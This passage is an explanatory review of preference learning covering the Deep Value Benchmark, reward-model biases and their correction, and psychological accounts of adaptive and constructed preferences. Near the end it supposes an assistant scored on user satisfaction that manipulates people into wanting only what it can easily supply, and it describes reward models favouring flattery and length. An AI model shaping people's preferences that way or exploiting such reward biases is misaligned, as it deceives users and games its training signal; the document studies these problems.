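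| Cheese usually on a dish; go to the dish | About 1% | Generally succeeded at lower shares than ordinary training |
| Usually 3 keys and 10 chests; collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at every share above zero with exact scores, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated ones |

With exact scores, ACCEL succeeded in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing. With estimated scores, it failed in the game where collecting keys, a means of opening chests, had become an end. The distinguishing levels in that game have ten keys but only three chests, so an agent seldom gets a high score by chance. If the agent has never done well in a level, the adversary's estimate of the best possible score there is too low, and so is its estimate of regret. As a result, ACCEL edited the wrong levels.

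None of the main methods could help if training contained no distinguishing levels, because the edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL sometimes succeeded even when training started with no distinguishing levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the rare levels. This is easy to arrange in a game, where the designer knows to reward chests and not keys, but a household robot has no such reliable reward for serving the cyclist. The first morning of free parking is a distinguishing level for her, but the robot can't calculate its regret for bringing the bicycle without already knowing why she rides. It could still look for mornings on which it would act differently depending on which explanation is right, and ask her about those.

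## Language models that predict a person's choices

A language model can predict a person's next choice from a list of past ones without further training, because it picks up patterns from the examples in its input. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two patterns models follow when both fit the examples perfectly. In one example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain her treatment options, even if she has to wait longer for an appointment. These doctors all happen to specialise in family medicine. An assistant that based its recommendations on her reason would suggest any doctor who explains things well, while one that used only the specialty would keep suggesting family doctors.

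### Building the benchmark

The benchmark pairs "deep values" with "shallow preferences", a distinction based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work. A deep value is something a person wants to want when she reflects on it, such as being honest. A shallow preference is something she simply wants, such as blue sweets rather than red ones.

Six of the eleven values are moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including not harming others (non-maleficence), correcting past wrongs (reparation) and being truthful (fidelity). The other five come from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values, including tradition and concern for everyone's welfare (universalism). The researchers reworded each value as a rule for an AI agent.

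GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposite surface features, such as formal and informal address, and 38 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. Twenty-eight raters judged whether such pairs reflected deep values or shallow preferences. Another 13 judged whether most people would favour one side, and how many interactions with AI the feature would apply to. The researchers kept 20 pairs that raters considered shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable. Excluding ratings at the midpoint, the raters' judgements of these pairs and the values matched the researchers' labels 91 per cent of the time.

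To make the choices realistic, the researchers took eight fields, such as law and healthcare, from a list of AI start-ups and took typical tasks in each field from a US government database of occupations. A language model then wrote the options. In a check on 200 choices, human raters who knew which value a user preferred predicted the intended option 91 per cent of the time. In another check, they matched options to the right combination of value and feature 98 per cent of the time.

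### A lawyer chooses an assistant

In one test item, a user chooses between AI agents for legal work. Four times, she picks the agent that tries to avoid causing harm and sends frequent updates over the one that corrects past mistakes and reports only when necessary. The model must then predict her choice when the reporting styles are swapped. Now the agent that avoids harm interrupts only when necessary, and the one that fixes errors sends frequent, detailed feedback. The benchmark counts the first agent as following her value (avoiding harm) and the second as following the surface feature (frequent updates).

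This item separates the two less cleanly than intended. One of the earlier options includes the claim that regular updates may help prevent problems. A user who believed this would want updates partly to avoid harm, and might reasonably choose the second agent.

### Results for nine models

The main test asked each model 12,000 questions, with 5, 20 or 40 earlier choices as examples. On average, the models followed the value in 30 per cent of cases. A model that ignored the examples and guessed would have scored about 50 per cent, so the models did use the examples but mostly followed the surface feature.

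The researchers also tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. One asked the model to reason step by step before answering, and the other told it to follow the user's underlying values if they conflicted with her shallow preferences. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the value.

| Model | Standard prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
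| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24 | 19 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 21 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35 | 21 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27 | 23 | 28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 23 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 30 | 36 |

Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the smaller model did better in only three of the five comparisons between models of the same family. Reasoning step by step lowered the average to 25 per cent, perhaps because the models' written reasons often mentioned the surface features. Instructing the models to follow values raised the average to 33 per cent.

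Scores also varied by value. Models followed tradition in 51 per cent of cases and universalism in 42 per cent, but did worst on fidelity and self-improvement. They tended to follow values that they rated as distinctive and uncommon. An option that respects traditional culture and religion may be easier to recognise than a truthful one.

### Why more examples didn't help

Suppose the lawyer values avoiding harm over correcting mistakes by an amount v, and frequent updates over occasional ones by an amount s. In every earlier choice, the agent she took had both advantages, so it was ahead by v + s. In the test, the agent that avoids harm gives occasional updates and the other gives frequent ones, so the first is ahead by v − s. She will choose the first if v is 3 and s is 1, but the other if v is 1 and s is 3. Both pairs of numbers give a lead of 4 in every earlier choice, so more choices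 of that kind couldn't distinguish them.

In terms of probability, if both explanations predict the earlier choices equally well, Bayes' rule gives

P(value | choices) / P(feature | choices) = P(value) / P(feature).

Seeing the choices does not change the odds between the explanations, so the score measures which one the model favoured to begin with. Here, as in general, choosing between explanations requires assumptions beyond the data. The results fit this account, since the models followed the value about equally often however many examples they saw (31 per cent with the fewest and 30 per cent with the most).

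The examples support the value and the feature equally only if the written options express both equally clearly. If the value is harder to spot, some of the user's choices will seem to go against it, and the examples will support the feature more strongly. But this effect should grow with the number of examples, so it was probably small.

Prior assumptions don't as easily explain why the models still mostly followed the surface feature when told to follow values. When the researchers gave models the same check as human raters, which named the user's preferred value, the models predicted the intended option 95 per cent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models have trouble inferring the value behind a set of choices. But the instruction didn't define what counts as a value, so a model that classed frequent updates as a matter of openness would have complied with it while still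 following the surface feature.

### Whether people would do better

The human raters never attempted the main task, because they always knew either the user's value or which attributes the options combined. An older experiment suggests what might have happened if they had. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) showed people two labelled sentences and asked them to label a third, without telling them which category determined the label. If "The researcher is in the museum" had one label and "The bear is in the meadow" had the other, the label could depend on whether the sentence was about a person or on whether the place was indoors.

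Many language models scored about 50 per cent. People generally did too, except on a task where the intended rule concerned negation, on which they scored 100 per cent. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation is especially noticeable to people, but not to the models. In a separate test that gradually revealed the rule through up to 20 varied examples, the best model did better than people.

If people expect moral values to guide choices, they might therefore beat the models on the lawyer's question because of that assumption rather than a better reading of the evidence. The assumption might also be wrong for legal software, since a lawyer may care more about constant interruptions than about the difference between avoiding mistakes and correcting them.

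*APM* (2026), a test of personalisation, pairs users' attributes with preferred styles at random, so a model can't score well by relying on stereotypes or by giving everyone long, polite answers. It has to infer each user's preferences from their earlier conversations.

### Deep values are not the same as terminal preferences

A person can endorse something on reflection without having a terminal preference for it, so the two distinctions cut across each other.

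| | She wants it for its own sake | She wants it for what it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Deep value | An assistant that tells the truth even when a lie would help her | An assistant that corrects its mistakes, because mistakes lose cases |
| Shallow preference | Blue sweets | Few updates, because they interrupt her work |

Someone who likes blue sweets may like them in every setting, and a robot that shops for her should remember that. A model that follows the surface feature in the benchmark may therefore be following a lasting preference. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the option that fits the value, and they think differences between models may be more useful than the raw scores.

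All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with models released in 2026. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) reports a related test that includes the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After users described their preferences in conversation, models applied them less well to new kinds of situation than to the original ones. With a reminder, however, several models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better on the new situations than they had on the original ones without one. This suggests that part of the difficulty was applying a known preference at the right moment. The test doesn't show how these models would choose between two explanations that fit equally well.

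### What reward models reward

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots on people's choices. They fit a reward function, called a *reward model*, to those choices. If people tend to pick answers that are both accurate and long, the reward model may learn to reward length.

Researchers measure how much such features matter by comparing answers that differ in only one of them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that it had rewritten both versions in a pair. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

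The reward models and language models tested as judges preferred the altered answer in more than 60 per cent of cases and disagreed with the majority of people in about 39 per cent. Reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of cases, and least about lists, which people also liked.

Part of the problem came from the training comparisons. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. Across all five features, the correlation with preference in the rewritten pairs was +0.36 for a reward model but −0.12 for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in their training data.

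Efforts to remove a bias can also reverse it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. An older reward model scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length, scored them lower, sometimes below short wrong answers. The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. When a correct answer began that way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

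Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by finding a direction in each model's internal activity that tracked each feature, then removing that direction. Flattery was harder to correct this way, perhaps because no single direction represents it.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Another remedy is to add training comparisons in which a surface feature does not indicate the better answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Training on these pairs reduced the model's disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery.

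The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did. The design makes this likely because the worse answer in every new pair has the feature, so a model can learn to penalise lists when it should learn to ignore them.

Ties avoid this problem because they present two answers as equally good. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines ties with pairs in which a language model has improved or damaged one aspect of quality, such as factual accuracy. The researchers made ties by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither was relevant and only surface differences remained. They didn't need to list the spurious features in advance, but they relied on a language model to identify what makes an answer good. Their method raised average accuracy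 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4 per cent.

More comparisons of the original kind won't do the same job. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, explain that reliance on a spurious feature can persist even with unlimited data if the feature keeps predicting people's choices. They studied a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. For a tie, the training error is

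−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where σ is the logistic function from the model of Alice's choices, and m is how much more the chatbot's training implicitly rewards one answer than the other. The error is smallest when m is 0. Each tie pushes the chatbot towards that point with a strength proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie with m = 2 pushes more than seven times as hard as one with m = 0.2.

Moya and colleagues therefore select the ties with the largest m, or estimate more precisely how each tie would affect reliance on the feature. Both methods reduced this reliance about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties. Choosing by m alone is provably best on average only under strong assumptions about how the ties differ.

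Rewriting an answer may change more than the intended feature. *DynaCF* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of free rewriting by a language model, to keep the answer's main content intact. A feature may also matter for some questions and not others. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details, each labeled by whether those details change what a correct answer requires. Its training method evens out the rewards within pairs where the details should make no difference, which made the models' answers more consistent without reducing their quality.

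### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A reward model that no longer favours long answers may still favour confident ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a test with only multiple-choice questions would not have revealed the drop in accuracy. The penalty probably discouraged the chatbot from expressing doubt because doing so takes extra words.

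There is a proof that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias to another feature, even if the tester knows the true reward. The trained chatbot may give answers unlike any in the set, just as the reaching robot unexpectedly folded its arm and spun. Testers therefore need to train a chatbot on the corrected reward, or use that reward to select among its answers, and then measure features of the answers besides the one they corrected. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

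Treating a surface feature as a bias also assumes that it doesn't matter to the person. Research on reward models treats length and formality as biases, but *APM* counts them among the preferences an assistant should learn. If the lawyer really likes frequent updates, training on ties that differ only in how often an agent reports would remove that preference.

The alternative is to ask the lawyer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends deliberately varying the possible causes of people's choices while collecting the data, instead of relying on whatever comparisons are available. An assistant could offer her several pairs of agents that are equally careful to avoid harm but differ in how often they report. Her answers would give an estimate of s, and subtracting it from v + s would give v.

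## Wants that began as means or as adaptations

Subtracting s from v + s works only if the lawyer has a fixed liking for frequent updates and a fixed concern about harm. The other methods allow for habits, mistakes and useful means, but they similarly assume that a person also has terminal preferences, which stay the same when her setting changes. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt this. Something a person first wanted as a means can become an end, people can stop wanting what they can't have, and on many questions a person may have no preference until somebody asks.

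### The sailor who became a banker

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that an adult motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. He called this *functional autonomy*. He was arguing against Sigmund Freud and William McDougall, who traced all adult motives back to a few instincts. In one of his examples, a young man goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea years later, when he is a wealthy banker. Others include a craftsman who can't bring himself to do shoddy work even when careful work loses him money, and a student who picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays with the subject for life.

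If Allport is right, a learner's correct conclusion can go out of date. Suppose a robot works out in the cyclist's first year that she rides only to save the parking fee. Over ten years she may come to love the ride without her daily behaviour showing it. If parking then becomes free, the robot will wrongly expect her to drive.

McDougall objected that if means turn into ends through frequent use, walking and getting dressed ought to be among our strongest motives, since we have practised them most. In response, Allport revised his theory to say that a skill motivates people only while they are still acquiring it, which is why toddlers walk for the sake of walking and adults mostly walk to get somewhere. On this view, art and science hold people's interest for life because nobody ever fully masters them. This fits the musician who always wants to play better, but it is less clear what the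 sailor still has to learn.

Behaviourists instead explained such wants as responses to chance reminders. An angler who has always fished on warm June days may feel like fishing whenever the weather is warm, and a similar reminder might set off the banker's longing. Allport replied that chance reminders can't explain why a motive persists despite obstacles, or why people seek out whatever feeds their interests.

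Allport's evidence included rats that carried on with a learned routine after eating their fill, and rats that kept taking a long path to food after learning a short one. Psychologists would now suspect a simpler explanation, habit, in both cases. Killeen, a psychologist at Arizona State University, writes that practised responses sometimes become "motivationally autonomous", and equates this with becoming habits. Allport later distinguished persistent routines and addictions from autonomous interests and values, and admitted that he had no simple test for whether a motive had become autonomous.

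The banker's longing is unlikely to be a plain habit, because he feels it far from any ship. If he charters a yacht, he is also doing something he never did as a sailor. But the longing could be a stored value. Suppose each paid voyage was worth 10 to him, so his stored value for going to sea settled at 10. He makes no voyages while he works at the bank, so he has no experience that would correct this value. If he then takes up sailing, and the sea is worth nothing to him without the wages, the update rule for stored values with a learning speed of 0.1 lowers the value to about 3.5 after ten trips. If the sea itself is worth 5 to him, the value is still about 6.7 after ten trips and levels off at 5.

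He may also long for the sea because he misses his shipmates. Two changes in his circumstances would help to separate these explanations.

| Why the banker longs for the sea | He often sails alone, unpaid | His old crew moves to his town |
|---|---|---|
| He loves the sea itself | He keeps sailing | He still longs for it |
| He has a stored value left over from his wages | He gradually loses interest | He still longs for it |
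| He misses his shipmates | He loses interest | The longing fades |

Even if the banker passes both tests, he may have loved the sea from his first voyage, in which case his love of it did not grow out of a means to something else. Allport's examples come from everyday observation and include no record of what the person wanted at the start. The missing record matters little for an assistant that only has to serve the banker now, which should carry over his love of the sea whatever its origin.

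### Habits of choosing a goal

The banker's stored value would have to belong to a goal, being at sea, and not to any particular action. In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested whether people store values this way. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) describe the design in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. In each round, people chose between two of four possible actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 usually led to a red one. Occasionally an action led to a green state instead, and all four actions were equally likely to do so.

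Suppose someone chooses action 1, aiming for blue, but lands in green and wins money there. If she plans, the win gives her no reason to prefer any action next time, because all four are equally likely to lead to green. If she habitually repeats actions that won money, she will favour action 1. The experimenters then offered action 3, which had played no part in the win but also usually led to blue. Across several experiments, wins and losses in green affected how often people chose action 3, apparently because they credited the outcome to the goal they had been pursuing.

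Kool and colleagues use the example of a journalist to explain why such a system would be useful. Because she needs interviews every day, she can adopt the goal of getting one without weighing it against every other way to spend the morning. She then has to plan how to get it, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident.

A habit of this kind can look much like a terminal preference. In the keys-and-chests game, an agent that habitually chooses keys as its goal would open a door to reach hidden keys, and so would an agent that wants keys for their own sake. So a learner that sees someone find new routes to the same goal can infer that she is pursuing it, but not that she would still choose it if she thought again.

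It is uncertain how persistent these habits are. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (2024), Ballard, Waskom and colleagues had 86 people judge moving shapes by colour, shape or direction, with a symbol on each trial showing which rule to use. For one rule, 85 per cent of correct answers earned money, compared with 15 per cent for the others. After a six-minute break, the researchers told everyone that there were no more rewards. People were still slightly faster under the rule that had paid well, and their odds of a correct answer were about 15 per cent higher. But the researchers found no reliable sign that people had become worse at switching to the other rules, which they would expect if a habit had formed. Because people were assigned a rule on each trial, the experiment measured how well they carried out a goal more than whether they would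 choose it.

Both experiments used goals that people had no interest in before they arrived. *GOALIATH*, a paper on goal-directed behaviour, warns that people's existing needs and intentions don't support such goals, so results about them may not represent everyday life. A few hundred trials with coloured shapes are therefore weak evidence about wants such as a banker's feelings about the sea.

### Sour grapes

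In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. He meant a process that people don't notice or control, and that spares them the frustration of wanting the impossible. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to be content, as the Stoics recommended. Elster saw adaptive preferences as a problem for anyone who judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, because by that standard the fox loses nothing if someone else takes the grapes.

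The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about lasting poverty. People who have little hope of improvement may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so their satisfaction hides how badly off they are. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of the widows, who were a particularly deprived group. The survey asked about health rather than wants, but an assistant that asked those widows whether they needed a doctor might have got an equally misleading answer.

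Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who worked with Sen, describes women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them to see their situation differently. They then began to demand better conditions. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholarship that extends the argument to preferences about work, care, risk and obedience.

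Adaptation violates a learner's assumption that the reward function stays the same across settings. Suppose a woman gives travel a reward of 0 while she can't afford it and 5 once she can. A learner with data from both settings will find no single reward function that fits, or will attribute the difference to something else. A learner with data from only the first setting can't detect the problem, because in that setting the woman never has a chance to turn down a trip.

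### How to recognise an adapted preference

One proposal is to examine how the preference arose. For Elster, a want is suspect if the person has it only because she lacked alternatives. But limited options shape almost everyone's tastes. A girl whose school offers no instrument except the violin may come to love it, and few people would tell her to distrust that love. A learner trying to infer someone's preferences also seldom has a record that goes back far enough to show how they arose.

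A second proposal is to check whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. The philosopher John Christman adds that she should also be able to accept the way she acquired it, once she knows what that was. The violinist would pass this test, since she can know all about her school and still be glad that she plays. The test works less well if the upbringing that gave a person the preference also shaped the standards she uses to judge it. A woman who grew up believing that a good wife obeys her husband may sincerely endorse her own obedience.

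The most direct test is to make the missing option available and see whether the person then wants it. Serene Khader, a philosopher who has written a book on adaptive preferences, counts a preference as a problem only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing and she would probably give it up under better conditions. Elster suggests watching what happens when options disappear again. Someone who moves from the country to the city and learns that she prefers it should still prefer the city after she moves back. If she goes back to preferring the country, she may be adapting to wherever she lives. A learner would therefore need to observe her before the move, after it and after her return, because the first two periods look the same whether she has learned what she prefers or adapted to where she lives.

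But new options take time to have an effect. A fox that has called grapes sour for years may not try one on the first day it can reach them, and a woman who can suddenly afford to travel may stay at home for a while out of habit. If her preference does change, the new one isn't necessarily truer, since she may now be adapting to richer neighbours.

### The charge of paternalism

All these tests allow an outsider to decide that a person doesn't really want what she says she wants. Uma Narayan, another philosopher, objects that Western writers too readily treat women in other cultures as dupes. She discusses women of the Pirzada community in Delhi, who live in seclusion and wear the veil in public. They resented the limits on their education and movement, but knew that the practice brought them respect and that they would suffer greatly if they defied it. They had adapted their behaviour but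 still wanted more education and freedom of movement.

In the terms used for the cyclist, wearing the veil was at least partly an instrumental response. Telling these women that they have absorbed the wrong preferences would therefore be mistaken and insulting. Making it easier to go unveiled would help, because they could then act on preferences they already have.

Nussbaum's remedy is to guarantee people certain opportunities and leave them free not to use them. Someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast. A household assistant could follow the same rule. If it suspects that a woman has stopped hoping for a better job, it can show her vacancies, but it shouldn't resign on her behalf or keep pressing her after she has said no. Offering an option is usually safer than imposing one because she can decline it. Being able to decline is less protection when the problem is temptation,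 as it was for the woman who walked past the doughnut shop.

### Preferences made on the spot

Adaptation changes a preference that already exists. Many decision researchers think that people often assemble their preferences only when they have to choose. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets like these:

- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average;
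- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A learner that relied on choices would give such a person the safer bet, while one that relied on prices would give her the riskier one. More answers of either kind would make each learner more confident without resolving the disagreement.

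Kanwal and Tran review many such effects. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. After choosing between two things, they often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. Asking someone about a preference can therefore partly create it. This complicates the advice to ask the lawyer about updates. If she has never thought about them, her first answer may depend on the wording, and she may then stick to it because she gave it.

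An assistant can do this on a much larger scale. If its designers score it on how satisfied people are, it could score well by leading people to want only what it can easily supply. Those people would then resemble the contented poor in Sen's examples. Kanwal and Tran propose judging AI systems partly by how they change people's preferences over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection and whether the system manipulated them.

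A learner should ask about a preference in more than one way. If a person gives the same answer whether she chooses, rates or names a price, the learner has some reason to apply that answer in a new setting. If her answers conflict, the learner should record the conflict and ask again when the decision comes up, showing her the actual options.

### When one number is too little

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and argue that preferences leave out too much to represent what people value. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or courage to decide between actions. A ranking of the options omits those concepts. Two people may both prefer to visit a sick friend, one out of kindness and the other out of duty. Their preferences match here but may differ if the friend would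 rather be alone.

Using a reward function also means assuming that the person can compare everything. Suppose a woman can't decide between a job by the sea and a job near her mother, and still can't after the seaside job's pay goes up by £100 a year. If a single number represented each job and the two numbers had been equal, the raise should have made her prefer the seaside job. She may instead regard the two jobs as good in ways that she can't convert into each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the alternative of giving each option a range. If the seaside job is worth between 40 and 60 and the other between 45 and 55, the ranges still overlap after 1 is added to the first, so neither job ranks higher. A learner that used ranges would leave the decision to her, whereas one that had to produce a single number for each job would pick a winner.

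They conclude that learning rewards suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would have to agree on. The paper is broad, and they describe its arguments as brief and not decisive. Their proposal also leaves much of the original problem unsolved, because a good assistant still has to know whether the cyclist wants her bicycle. But it helps when her preferences change or conflict. An assistant that follows a reward function then has to decide which version of her to obey, whereas a good human assistant would point out the conflict and let her resolve it.

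### The professor and the closed door

The way people cope with obstacles suggests that they have at least some stable ends. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it has closed for renovation. When he notices his mistake, he goes to another door. Habit explains why he went to the first door but not why he went to the second, which he may never have used before. Both routes lead to his office, so the natural explanation is that he wanted to get there all along.

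Kanwal and Tran stress how changeable preferences are, but they accept this kind of stability. They cite research in which people keep a goal and switch to other means when circumstances change. They also describe preferences as layered, with passing urges at one level and fairly persistent values at another. A person may therefore form a preference between two bets on the spot and still have wanted financial security for decades.

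Psychologists disagree about how much such an end explains. Murayama and Jach object to explaining behaviour by high-level motives without saying what produces them (*A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*). Scarantino (2025) replies in *Motivational constructs* that motives are real and can cause behaviour. A learner doesn't need to settle this dispute if assuming an end helps it predict which door the professor will try next.

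The professor's example shows only that he kept the same goal when one door was closed. He may want to reach his office because he has a deadline, and he may lose interest in the building when he retires. A learner needs to identify goals that last as long as it will act on them, which may be an afternoon for a delivery robot and decades for a household robot.

### When it is worth asking

Suppose the banker is retiring and wants his assistant to find him a house. If he loves the sea itself, a coastal house is worth 10 more to him than an inland one. If his longing is left over from his years of paid voyages, the coastal house is worth 4 less, because it costs more and he will soon tire of the view. If the two are equally likely, choosing the coast gains him 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average. If the assistant could first find out which was true, it would choose the coast only if he loved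 the sea itself, for an average gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 5 − 3 = 2. If the assistant were already 90 per cent sure that he loves the sea itself, finding out would be worth only 0.4, and it might reasonably decide not to bother him with questions.

It also has to ask a question whose answer depends on which explanation is right. If it asks whether he misses the sea, he will say yes in either case. They would both learn more if he rented a cottage on the coast for a few months and sailed every week. The trial takes more time and money than a question, so it makes sense before he buys a house but not before he books a weekend away.
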